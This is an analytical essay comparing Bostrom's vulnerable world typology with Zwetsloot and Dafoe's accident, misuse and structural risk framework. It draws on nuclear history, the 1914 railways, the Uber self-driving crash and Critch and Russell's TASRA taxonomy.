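On the first question, they would check whether a technology blurs the line between attack and defence, creates uncertainty, opens new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes competition look winner-take-all. Blurring attack and defence is part of the problem in "safe first strike", and Bostrom's X measures the trade-off between private gain and public harm. In one of their examples, states already feel strong pressure to break into one another's computer networks pre-emptively, and that pressure would grow if AI helped attackers more than defenders. The final harm need not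 involve AI. For example, AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and so frighten states into a war fought without autonomous weapons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the Uber crash as their domestic example of the second question. Their international example is the view of Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents but thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. Legislatures and courts can impose a safety rule on rival companies at once, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no overarching authority could do the same for countries. This is very close to what Bostrom means by limited global governance.

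*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls the two groups of cases "AI risks with structural causes" and "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". It also treats structural risk as a perspective. Any risk can be examined for structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed. Bostrom's types are categories of vulnerability, so they cannot match a perspective one to one. The comparison therefore needs a definition of structural risk that some cases fit and others do not.

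*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by a Google DeepMind team that includes Dafoe, defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. (Alignment here means that the system does not knowingly act against its developer's intent.) The paper uses Zwetsloot and Dafoe's observation about what happens when one agent changes as the definition of structural risk.

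Bostrom applies nearly the same test when he discusses caution as a remedy. He writes that greater caution by one actor alone might not help much against a Type-2a vulnerability and would do "basically nothing" against Type-2b or Type-1. Type-2b clearly passes the test, because if four billion people are ruining the climate and one of them stops, the outcome is the same.

"Safe first strike" between two superpowers is a less certain case. If one government gave up its ability to strike first and the other could verify this, the second would no longer have to fear an attack. Unless conquest was profitable, it would then have no reason to launch one, so changing one agent would have removed the danger. But if the first government only decided in secret not to attack, its rival would be as frightened as before and might still strike. Replacing one leader might also achieve little, since the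 successor would face the same pressures.

Type-2a therefore passes the test only when the change is invisible, when the successor inherits the same pressures, or when conquest is advantageous. Type-1 ("easy nukes") passes more easily, because arresting one of 8,000 attackers hardly matters. This counts against pairing Type-1 with misuse and Type-2a with structure.

### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example, the European railways before the First World War, resembles "safe first strike". The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling explained the mechanism in his book *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026). Railways and army reserves together made "a ponderous mechanism of mobilization" that was both hard and dangerous to stop once it had started. The steps a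 country took to prepare for war were the same ones it would take to start one, so its neighbours could not safely assume that it was only preparing to defend itself. In the terms of the pre-emption example, a government that waited while its rival mobilized risked incurring b, and all-or-nothing timetables removed the milder options between waiting and full mobilization.

Bostrom does not classify the railways, but Type-2a is the only one of his types that comes close. A few powerful governments made the decisions, which rules out Type-1 and Type-2b. Type-0 does not fit either, because on this account the governments mobilized out of fear of one another, which well-coordinated governments would not have felt. The railways had the incentives of Type-2a, but the First World War fell far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the railways were at worst a grey ball. They still illustrate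 structural risk, which has no such threshold.

It is less clear that the railways created the incentives. Van Evera (1984) lists them, with machine guns and barbed wire, among the developments that gave defenders a large and growing advantage before 1914. He argues that Europeans nevertheless believed attackers had the advantage, an error he calls "the cult of the offensive". If he is right, the railways made attacking less rewarding than leaders supposed, and much of the pressure to move first came from a false belief, which is harder to attribute to the railways. Such a belief is enough for Bostrom, since the "safe first strike" incentive applies even if the attacker only thinks it will survive. It is also a structural problem for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who list misunderstanding among the things to look for.

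Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, reports that scholars have challenged the older view that the First World War was inadvertent or that strict adherence to mobilization schedules caused it. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, asks who could have stopped the supposedly runaway trains, and answers that war offices nominally had the power but generals played the decisive role in practice. If particular generals could have stopped the trains and chose not to, the war begins to look like the work of identifiable people. Defenders of the structural account would have to show that other generals in the same posts would have made the same choice, which is very hard to do for a single event.

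### When the harmful act is deliberate

"Structural" is an odd word for a first strike, which is a decision to kill millions of people. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, made a related point in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. The word suggests to him that the problem lay in the structure and that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Type-2a includes both the terrified leader in "safe first strike", who has some excuse, and a leader who attacks for farmland, who has none, because Bostrom asks whether the incentive would move normal actors, regardless of whether they would be to blame.

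Whether the strike is also misuse depends on the definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as unethical use, which certainly includes the attack for farmland and arguably includes the pre-emptive attack. Anderljung and Hazell's definition depends on the intention to achieve a harmful outcome and seems to cover both. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* requires a malicious purpose, which probably excludes a purely defensive pre-emptive strike.

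Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A government that builds its own AI-guided weapons and uses them as planned does not go against any developer's intent, so even an unprovoked attack would not be misuse under this definition. It would have to count as structural or fall outside their risk areas altogether. They accept that some risks may fall outside, since they do not claim that the areas are exhaustive. The definition suits a company that wants to stop customers from abusing its product, but it works badly for states that make their own weapons.

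The triad can easily accommodate a "safe first strike" because Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not require structural harms to be innocent. They say explicitly that crisis escalation and the erosion of privacy can also be malicious. A first strike can be misuse in its final step and still have earlier structural causes, so its closest equivalent in the triad is a combination of misuse and structure.

Some of Bostrom's lesser-known examples make the combination even harder to avoid. In "runaway mob", which he files under Type-2b, a mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, and so keeps growing. Each member takes part in murder, but fear would make joining the normal choice. He also describes a special case of Type-2a in which a number of regimes together reach the threshold of devastation by killing their own people. Today this would usually cause revolts and wreck the economy. If an AI police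 force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the workers, a sufficiently ruthless ruler might find that it paid. (Bostrom adds that the same technologies would often weaken the motive, since the ruler would be secure and rich without any killing.)

One can call this last case structural because technology changes the rulers' incentives. But no rival forces them to act, and a well-intentioned ruler would feel no pressure to kill most of a nation for more power or resources. The case also fits poorly with Bostrom's own account of what unites the Type-2 vulnerabilities, because a ruler who would do this is hardly "normally motivated". He offers the case only by assuming an extremely pessimistic view of political leaders.

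### Harms outside Bostrom's threshold

The social harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute to structural mechanisms fall far short of civilizational devastation. AI might favour big companies and produce monopolies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, or make personal data easier to collect and sell. Some of these harms work much like Type-2b vulnerabilities. A person who hands over data in return for a free service gains a little, and may make it slightly easier for companies to draw conclusions about everybody else. When millions of people do the same, privacy shrinks.

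The two categories also differ in the kinds of harm they cover. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) extends structural risk to any situation in which competition makes people trade something valuable for an advantage. Safety is the familiar example, but he also mentions sustainability, privacy and equality. He warns that ungoverned military and economic competition could, in the long run, shape humanity's future around whatever competes best, whether or not it is good for anyone. The result could be a permanent, worldwide disaster without mass death, in which GDP holds steady or even rises. Bostrom's ordinary threshold would exclude such a disaster, but his stricter existential version might include it, since that version counts permanent damage to humanity's potential.

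Structural risk can also be given a severity threshold. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to harms serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", which brings structural risk much closer to Type-2a and Type-2b. They leave structural risks out of their technical programme because each often needs its own approach, and many require new norms or institutions that AI developers cannot easily create.

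Evidence about severe structural harms from AI is still thin. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that AI systems use to act on the world, discusses what could happen if such systems replaced human operators on a large scale. They could act faster than people, and similar training could lead many of them to act alike. In March 2026 the study called these risks "mostly theoretical". That judgement applies to one new kind of structural risk, but competitive pressure has already contributed to at least one death, in the Uber crash.

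### Structure as a background condition

Bostrom also uses the word "structural", but for conditions that underlie his types. In his conclusion, he traces the root cause of civilization's exposure to two "structural properties" of the present world order, weak preventive policing and weak global governance. Weak policing matters most for Type-1, which the simple matching assigns to misuse.

Structure therefore appears twice in Bostrom's scheme. The two weaknesses are the background to Types 1, 2a and 2b, and in Types 2a and 2b a technology also adds a particular incentive to do harm. Looking for structure only in the two incentive types would miss the conditions that make "easy nukes" so dangerous.

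Background conditions also stay much the same in Bostrom's account while the technology changes, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more interested in how each alters the other. Bostrom acknowledges that incentives affect which inventions people make, and pictures "a throng of scuffling prospectors" reaching into the urn for gold, glory and citations. But his typology sorts the dangers of a technology once people have it, and he says much less about why they built it carelessly.

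His two properties also don't account for every structural risk. Uber's engineers switched off the brake in a country with courts, legislatures and safety agencies. This was not the kind of act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes, and stopping it would not have required an agreement between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the biggest obstacle to correcting such incentives within a country tends to be regulators who lack resources and competence. Regulators might still lack both in a world that could intercept every terrorist and prevent every war.

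## Hidden technological hazards compared with accidents

Uber's engineers did not want anyone to die, and most people would call the crash an accident even after learning about the pressures behind it. Bostrom sets a much stricter standard for Type-0, his category for accidental devastation. It requires that the people who used the technology meant no harm and would have used it even if they had no rivals. Most accidents fail the second condition or do far too little damage to count, so Type-0 matches the accident category less closely than it first seems to.

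### Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

Bostrom introduces Type-0 with two episodes from nuclear history. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, realized that a nuclear explosion would create a temperature never before reached on Earth, and worried that it might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, informed his superior and ordered further calculations.

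Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists found that the air would always lose more energy to radiation than the reaction produced. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the most dangerous values. Even so, as Bostrom notes, they thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The first nuclear test, Trinity, had taken place in July 1945, before the report, without igniting the atmosphere.

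The second episode, the Castle Bravo test, ended worse. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with lithium-based fuel in the Marshall Islands. According to Bostrom, scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons (range 4 to 8) because they assumed that only one isotope, lithium-6, would contribute. But lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment. The Nuclear Museum reports that radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, contaminating people on nearby atolls, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

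Bostrom thinks we may have been lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one. In a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists could overlook this as easily as they overlooked lithium-7. All life on Earth would then have ended in 1945.

The comparison shows that able physicists can get an important calculation badly wrong, but it probably overstates how close the ignition calculation came to a similar mistake. The Castle Bravo team was trying to predict the most likely yield, and such a prediction can easily be too low. The 1946 report used pessimistic assumptions to find out whether a disaster was possible at all.

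It is also debatable whether the danger of Castle Bravo was hidden. In *Castle Bravo revisited*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calls the radiological disaster "utterly avoidable", despite the uncertainty about yield and weather. The bomb exploded at the surface of a coral reef, which breaks into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly while still very radioactive. Mike, a 1952 hydrogen bomb test on a reef, had produced similar contamination, but the fallout drifted over open sea. Monitors seem to have worked only on the islands, and many planners concluded that Mike had produced very little fallout.

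In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein also doubts that the scientists forgot about lithium-7. As he understands it, they were unsure how well it would burn and had planned a separate test of it well before Castle Bravo, though they did not expect good results. If he is right, they knew about the uncertainty but underestimated it, which makes the mistake harder to call pure bad luck.

### The coordination test

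In Bostrom's full definition, a civilization that discovers a Type-0 technology will by default suffer "inadvertent" devastation from its hidden risk. By "inadvertent" he means that the disaster is unintended and comes from bad luck rather than a failure of coordination. A disaster is inadvertent in this sense if nobody was trying to cause devastation and the key actors, given what they believed about the technology, would still have used it had they been able to coordinate adequately.

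The disaster is Type-0 if the actors would have gone ahead even without rivals, expecting the benefits to outweigh the downsides, and Type-2a if they took the risk only because of rivalry. In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to impose a chance of devastation on everyone else, which Bostrom calls a risk externality. The category therefore covers reckless gambles as well as deliberate attacks.

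"Castle Bravissimo" does not clearly pass the test. Bostrom supposes that careful calculations had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would have feared that a 1 per cent risk might not deter Hitler, and they might have tested the bomb to avoid a Nazi nuclear monopoly. The rivalry could therefore end the world even though nobody in the scenario wants that.

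Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, gave some evidence of what the real leaders would have done when he discussed the danger with the novelist Pearl Buck for an article published in 1959. According to Inside Science, he told her that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* nonetheless presents fear of a German bomb as the reason he and Oppenheimer continued.

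If Buck's account is accurate, Compton would have refused Bostrom's 1 per cent gamble despite the threat from Hitler. But the account is a recollection from many years later, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected its figure. He wrote in the 1970s that ignition had never been a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible". Compton's personal limit also might not have bound a government at war.

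A simple calculation, not Bostrom's, shows how much rivalry can change the decision. Let q be the estimated chance that the test ends life on Earth, and count that outcome as a loss of 1. Suppose a government believes that waiting ten years would bring a 20 per cent chance of a Nazi monopoly, which it considers a tenth as bad as extinction. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the government tests the bomb if q is below 2 per cent. The limit is slightly higher if the government also fears that Germany would carry out the same dangerous test.

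In a coordinated world, waiting would only delay any peaceful benefits of the work. If the loss from that delay is 0.00001, the coordinated world tests the bomb only if q is below 1 in 100,000. If q is 1 per cent, Bostrom's figure, the government in a race tests the bomb and the coordinated world waits, so a disaster would be Type-2a. If q is three in a million, both test it, and a disaster would be Type-0. The same bomb can therefore belong to either type, depending on how likely people thought a disaster was before the test.

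The bomb may be an even weaker example of Type-0 than this suggests. Bostrom writes in a note that if humanity would want to put off nuclear weapons for ten years, it might as well do so permanently. A world without serious rivalries would have little use for them, and might not test one even if the test looked safe. The same problem applies to Castle Bravo, since the United States was developing hydrogen bombs in an arms race. Hidden hazards in weapons will therefore rarely be clean examples of Type-0.

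The rivalry need not be real to create pressure to proceed. Inside Science reports that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect of a burning planet. Bostrom mentions that this may have further dampened Hitler's interest in the weapon. Waiting was safer for the Americans than they knew, but they had no reliable way to find out.

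### "Surprising strangelets"

Bostrom's clearer example is a modern high-energy physics experiment that starts a self-sustaining conversion of ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. He cites studies of this scenario and of related ones, in which an accelerator creates a stable black hole or causes empty space to decay into another state. According to these studies, the chance of disaster is completely negligible.

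He sees two ways in which the disaster could still happen. The world might be extraordinarily unlucky, or the studies might contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculations did. He considers a flaw far more likely. Suppose a study gives a chance of one in a billion, but one such study in 10,000 is seriously wrong, and the true chance in those cases is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

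A hidden flaw also fits the definition better. An outcome with a true probability of one in a billion is hardly a technology's "default outcome", even if it happens. But if the physicists have misunderstood nature and such experiments reliably destroy planets, devastation is the default, and any civilization that does this kind of physics without discovering the mistake will probably cause it.

The example passes the coordination test more easily than the bomb does because scientists could want to run the experiment even in a perfectly cooperative world. People who coordinate well can still accept some risks. Bostrom points to economic models in which a rational planner weighs growth against the danger that some innovations will shorten lives.

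He concedes that even strangelets may involve some coordination failure. The people who fund science may care more than taxpayers do about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety or practical benefits. Nations also compete for prestige, so they may spend more on particle physics than a coordinated world would. These pressures are weaker than the fear of Hitler, but if they were the only reason anybody built the accelerator, the disaster would not be a pure Type-0 either. It is therefore better to treat bad luck and coordination failure as two contributions to a disaster and ask which was decisive.

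In another note, Bostrom describes Type-0 as "the limiting case of a Type-1", one that requires no ill-intentioned actors. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a single team of five malicious people is enough to cause devastation. In "surprising strangelets", normally responsible people cause it after giving the technology ordinary scrutiny. On this view, hidden hazards and easy destruction are on the same scale, measured by the number of malicious people a disaster requires. The triad instead puts malice and malfunction in separate categories.

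The note makes sense as a way of counting culprits but is a poor guide to prevention, because eliminating the apocalyptic residual would end every Type-1 vulnerability without affecting Type-0 vulnerabilities.

### Accidents with competitive causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify a harm as an accident if it came from a system behaving in an unintended way. People who study accident risk worry especially about learning systems whose complex and opaque workings make failures hard to anticipate. They try to make such systems interpretable, so that people have some insight into what a system is doing, and robust, so that an error or a new situation does not cause a catastrophic failure. Neither the classification nor this work depends on whether the developers had rivals.

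The definition applies awkwardly to some of the cases above. Castle Bravo behaved in an unintended way, but in "surprising strangelets" the accelerator may work exactly as designed while ordinary matter responds unexpectedly. This counts as an accident only if "system" includes the experiment's effects on the world around it.

The Uber crash raises the opposite difficulty. Engineers had deliberately disabled the emergency brake, so in a narrow sense it behaved as they had arranged. No one intended the death, but the loss of protection was part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe, quoting an account of the episode, call "dangerous trade-offs with safety".

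Bostrom's coordination test helps explain what went wrong. If every company had agreed to keep its emergency brakes on, Uber's engineers would have had much less reason to fear looking bad beside their competitors. An agreement alone would not have removed the pressure to impress the new chief executive. But he reportedly doubted the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects, so some of that pressure also came from the market.

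The crash was far too small to count as a Type-2a vulnerability, but it followed the same pattern. The company stood to gain from a smoother ride, while people on the road bore much of the risk and had no say in the decision. Preventing such a crash may therefore require an industry-wide rule as well as better engineering.

### The dispute over negligence

The discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher David Krueger, includes an argument about whether to call such cases accidents at all. Krueger expects companies to deploy dangerous AI carelessly because they gain from it while others bear much of the risk, and he thinks this happens with most technologies that have large externalities unless they are regulated. In his view, calling the result an "accident" suggests that it was unpredictable and excuses people who should have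 known better. He thinks "misuse" is no better, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, wanted to keep a simple distinction between disasters that the people who switched on a system wanted and those they did not. Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident". His point has some force in the Uber case, because engineers who switch off an emergency brake know it will no longer stop the car, even if they hope it will never need to.

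Rohin Shah, replying to the original post, argued that calling a product's failure an "accident" does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Byrnes made a similar point about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The president's commission on it used the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. On the other side, one commenter noted that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that no one is at fault.

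Shah and Byrnes are right that, in ordinary usage, an accident can be foreseeable and somebody's fault, and the triad's definition does not exclude negligence either. Krueger called Shah's remark a good point but still worried that the word "accident" would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when competition will keep pushing them to be less careful. The point about usage does not resolve this worry, which closely resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's reason for adding structure to accident and misuse. Krueger's main objection is likewise to the use of "accident" and "misuse" as the only two options.

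However, who is to blame for a disaster is a separate question from whether a coordination failure caused it. A leader who takes a terrible risk because a rival is about to take a worse one may deserve some sympathy, but the resulting disaster would still be Type-2a. The planners who misread the Mike test deserve criticism even if the arms race had nothing to do with their mistake. To classify a disaster in Bostrom's scheme, one has to ask what would have happened without the rivalry.

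### How much of the accident category is Type-0

Neither Bostrom nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare Type-0 with accident risk, but their definitions imply that Type-0 is only a small part of accident risk. Car crashes and biased algorithms are far too minor to devastate civilization. Some other accidents could be large enough but depend on rivalry. A nuclear false alarm, for instance, is so dangerous because hostile states keep missiles ready to launch.

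There is good reason to expect most accidents that could devastate civilization to be Type-2a. If people know of a serious risk to civilization, a coordinated world will usually prefer to wait and study it, because a delay does little harm compared with losing everything. Someone who goes ahead anyway probably does so because a competitor might get there first, or because they would enjoy most of the benefit and bear little of the harm. Either incentive makes the case Type-2a if the actor is powerful enough to cause the damage.

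This does not cover every case. Thousands of clumsy amateurs with a dangerous technology would be closer to Type-1 or Type-2b, depending on how much harm each could do. A laboratory with no rival might also cause a disaster because laziness or vanity made it careless. That disaster would not be Type-0 if the laboratory had skipped the ordinary scrutiny that Bostrom assumes. It would be Type-2a only if the effort saved counts as an incentive, which stretches the category but is consistent with his idea of a risk externality.

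The claim that most such accidents are Type-2a is also hard to check against history. Teller thought of atmospheric ignition three years before the first nuclear test, and physicists studied strangelets without ever seeing one cause harm. Both dangers are well known because somebody suspected them in advance. A real Type-0 hazard might give no such warning, and a civilization that met one would probably not survive to record it, so the historical record may undercount these hazards.

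## Who can cause harm and how harm comes about: the two axes

Changing the details of a case can change its classification under one scheme but not the other. A nuclear test that ignited the atmosphere would be an accident under the triad, but it could be Type-0 or Type-2a in the typology, depending on whether rivalry made the leaders take the risk. A nuclear first strike is Type-2a whether a state attacks for farmland or out of fear, but under the triad the attack for farmland is plainly misuse, while structural causes contribute a great deal to the attack made out of fear.

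### What each scheme sorts by

Bostrom's definitions depend on three facts about a dangerous technology: how many actors can do great harm with it, how strongly ordinary incentives push them to do so, and whether anyone knows about the danger. A rough calculation, which is not his, shows how the number of actors and their incentives separate three of the types. His threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population is 1.2 billion deaths. Dividing this by the number of people or states who do the damage gives the deaths that each must cause on average:

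| Type | Actors able to do the damage | Share who do it | Deaths each must cause on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-2a | 9 nuclear-armed states | 1 in 9 | 1.2 billion |
| Type-1 | 8 billion people | 1 in a million | 150,000 |
| Type-2b | 8 billion people | 1 in 2 | 0.3 |

The shares are illustrative assumptions, as is the single attacking state in the top row. In the bottom row, each person who takes the "slightly damaging action" of Type-2b is responsible for about a third of a death. Most people would think that very serious, even though nobody could identify the victim, so the action is slight only in comparison with the whole catastrophe.

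Type-0 has no row because its distinguishing feature is ignorance, which could mislead one laboratory or a billion households.

Counting the actors also takes some judgement. Bostrom counts nine nuclear-armed states, but he adds in a note that many people within a state may be able to launch a weapon. He cites the claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, that the authority to launch extended several levels down the chain of command for much of the Cold War. Counting officers instead of governments would move nuclear weapons a little closer to Type-1.

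Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify harms by their source, which can be someone's intent, a system's malfunction, or the situation in which people made their choices. The classification doesn't depend on how many other people could have done the same thing.

### Conditions and paths, thresholds and overlaps

The two schemes also classify different things. Bostrom classifies conditions of the world, and a vulnerability can begin, end or last forever without any catastrophe. He notes that a civilization could stay vulnerable even after losing the ability to make nuclear bombs, if enough existing ones survived. Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify paths to harm, and several paths can start from the same condition. In a civilization with leftover bombs, for example, a fanatic might set one off, an old one might explode by itself, or two frightened towns might each rush to use theirs first.

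Scale matters in Bostrom's typology but not in the triad. Even one deepfake fraud counts as misuse, but Bostrom's typology includes such frauds only if their combined harm is devastating.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also let their perspectives overlap, whereas Bostrom tries to assign each case to one type. When he saw that "Castle Bravissimo" might be Type-2a, he tightened the definition of Type-0 and looked for a clearer example. But he does not claim that his four types never overlap or that they cover every danger.

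### The four types crossed with the three causes

The table below crosses the two schemes. Neither Bostrom nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew up such a table, so the placement of each case is an inference. The triad's perspectives overlap, but the table gives each its own column and lists each case under the cause that best explains it.

| | Intent | Malfunction | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type-1** (easy destruction) | A man destroys a city out of hatred, with a home-made nuclear bomb | (empty) | (empty) |
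| **Type-2a** (incentives for powerful actors) | A state launches a nuclear first strike to seize farmland | A bomb test ignites the atmosphere after fear of a rival made the leaders hurry | Two states each fear a first strike, and one of them attacks |
| **Type-2b** (incentives for many weak actors) | Millions of fraudsters use deepfakes to rob people until the world economy collapses | Thousands of amateur laboratories save money on containment, and a deadly microbe escapes from one | Billions of people burn cheap fuel on a planet with a very sensitive climate |
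| **Type-0** (hidden hazard) | (empty) | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | Households everywhere use a refrigerant that works perfectly, and nobody discovers in time that it is ruining the climate |

The amateur laboratories are Type-2b only if a small chance of disaster counts as slight damage. Bostrom already lets a chance of devastation count under Type-2a, so extending this to Type-2b seems fair. Suppose there are 20,000 laboratories, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of releasing a microbe that devastates civilization. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent in a year and more than 50 per cent over four years. None of the owners wants this, and any one laboratory is very unlikely to cause it.

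The refrigerant is a variation on Bostrom's CFC example, which he offers as a version of "worse global warming". The case is Type-0 if nobody could have known about the damage, because even a well-coordinated world would have used the chemical. If scientists discover the effect and people carry on regardless, it is clearly Type-2b. Even before the discovery, the harm fits Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk, because it results from many people's combined choices and no single household could have prevented it. Better coordination would not have prevented it either, since nobody knew about the damage, so a harm can be structural in their sense without any failure of coordination.

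No Type-1 case falls under malfunction, because the definition of Type-1 refers to people who would destroy civilization on purpose. Suppose that a cult plans to release a plague next month but accidentally drops the flask today. Preventing that accident would have delayed the plague by only a month.

The same definition keeps Type-1 out of the situation column. Members of the apocalyptic residual act even when they stand to lose a great deal, so ordinary incentives do not explain why they attack, though incentives may well explain how they got the means. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes researchers who spread an AI model because publication helps their reputations, and other people who then use it to mass-produce misinformation. In "easy nukes", some physicists pass on the secret to impress their colleagues. A table that sorted cases by their earlier causes would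 therefore have an entry for Type-1 in the situation column.

The third empty cell is Type-0 under intent, because nobody can intend a catastrophe that is hidden from everyone. A government might intend a lesser harm by using a new weapon in a small war, without knowing that it would ignite the air. This would not meet Bostrom's test for Type-0, however, because well-coordinated states would presumably not have been fighting.

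Translating one scheme into the other would require each type to have a single cause and each cause a single type. Only Type-1 comes close. A Type-2a danger can have any of the three causes, and a disaster caused by a malfunction can belong to any of three types. Many harms also fit only one scheme. The Uber crash fits one of the causes but none of the types. The deluded man who bombs a city in order to heal it fits a type, but none of the causes applies, because he means well, his bomb works and no outside pressure drove him to use it.

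### Clarke's objection

The table depends on judging which cause best explains each case. Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, came to doubt that such judgements mean much. The post had said that the Uber crash was well described as an accident, although it also had structural causes. After a reader objected that the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety, Clarke replied that he would now say only that the crash "can partly be described as an accident".

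He also came to think that the distinctions mostly added needless abstraction. He wrote that when something goes wrong, the reason can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and is often "a complicated mixture of all three". One could classify a harm as misuse, an accident or a structural harm according to which of these was mostly responsible, but he found it unclear what "mostly" means.

If the Uber crash required both career pressure and poor judgement, then removing either would have prevented it, and there is no more reason to call one the main cause than the other. One can still ask which remedy would reduce the risk most, but the answer depends partly on which remedies are available, so it can change while the causes stay the same.

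Bostrom's types avoid part of the problem because his coordination test, which separates Type-0 from Type-2a, has a yes or no answer. But the answer concerns a hypothetical world, and Bostrom finds it unclear in the case of "Castle Bravissimo".

Bostrom's types are also hard to apply to some cases, because the number of actors and the strength of their incentives vary by degrees. Suppose 200 governments could each do a fiftieth of the damage needed for devastation. None could devastate civilization alone, as actors in Type-2a normally can, but none is "individually insignificant", as Bostrom says of the actors in Type-2b. The amateur laboratories are also hard to classify. Each could cause a catastrophe by itself, so one might call the owners powerful actors with an incentive to cut corners, which would make the case Type-2a. But the capability is also widely spread, as in Type-1, though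 the owners have no apocalyptic motives.

Another comment on the post suggests borrowing a finer scale from the law. It runs from intent through oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of harm) and negligence (a risk the person should have known about) to accident (a risk the person could not have been expected to know about). This scale brings the schemes closer together because it grades what people knew as well as what they wanted. The man with the home-made bomb acts with intent. People who knowingly burn fuel on the sensitive planet act with something like oblique intent, leaders who accept a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere are reckless, and the physicists in "surprising strangelets" have an accident. But the scale leaves out incentives and how many other people could do the same thing.

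### Schemes that combine the axes

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort large-scale risks from AI by accountability. They ask whose actions led to a risk, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from safety engineers, who start from a failure and divide its possible causes at each branch so that none is left out. Critch and Russell point out that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

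They end up with six types:

- Diffusion of responsibility: no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm.
- Bigger than expected: the technology affects society far more than its creators foresaw.
- Worse than expected: the creators wanted a large effect, but it turns out to be harmful.
- Willful indifference: the creators do not care enough about the harm to stop it.
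- Criminal weaponization: criminals use the technology to do harm.
- State weaponization: states use it in war.

Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe on diffusion of responsibility and give the 2010 "flash crash" as an example. Share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Willful indifference covers some of the cases that don't fit clearly under accident or misuse. In Critch and Russell's invented example, a company learns from automated tests that it gains users by making them cause problems for one another. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy.

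Critch and Russell separate misuse by criminals from misuse by states, roughly where Bostrom divides Type-1 from Type-2a. This distinction helps in choosing remedies. They suggest countering criminals with a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that people can run it but cannot remove its safety checks, though they admit that current versions are too inefficient to be practical. The technique might also stop states that lack strong AI laboratories. A state with a strong laboratory could build its own system, so they also look for ways to weaken such states' reasons for war, such as AI tools that help governments negotiate treaties. They concede that this "may be a long shot". The choice of remedy thus depends on how much an actor can do without help, which is much closer to Bostrom's concerns than to the triad's.

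Critch and Russell's six types combine the two axes only partially. A war of conquest and a pre-emptive attack made out of fear would both count as state weaponization, although a treaty that reassured both sides might prevent only the pre-emptive attack. The criminal type also doesn't distinguish a technology that three criminals could use from one that anybody could. The claim that the six types cover everything depends heavily on diffusion of responsibility, which Critch and Russell describe as a hedge in case the other five leave something out.

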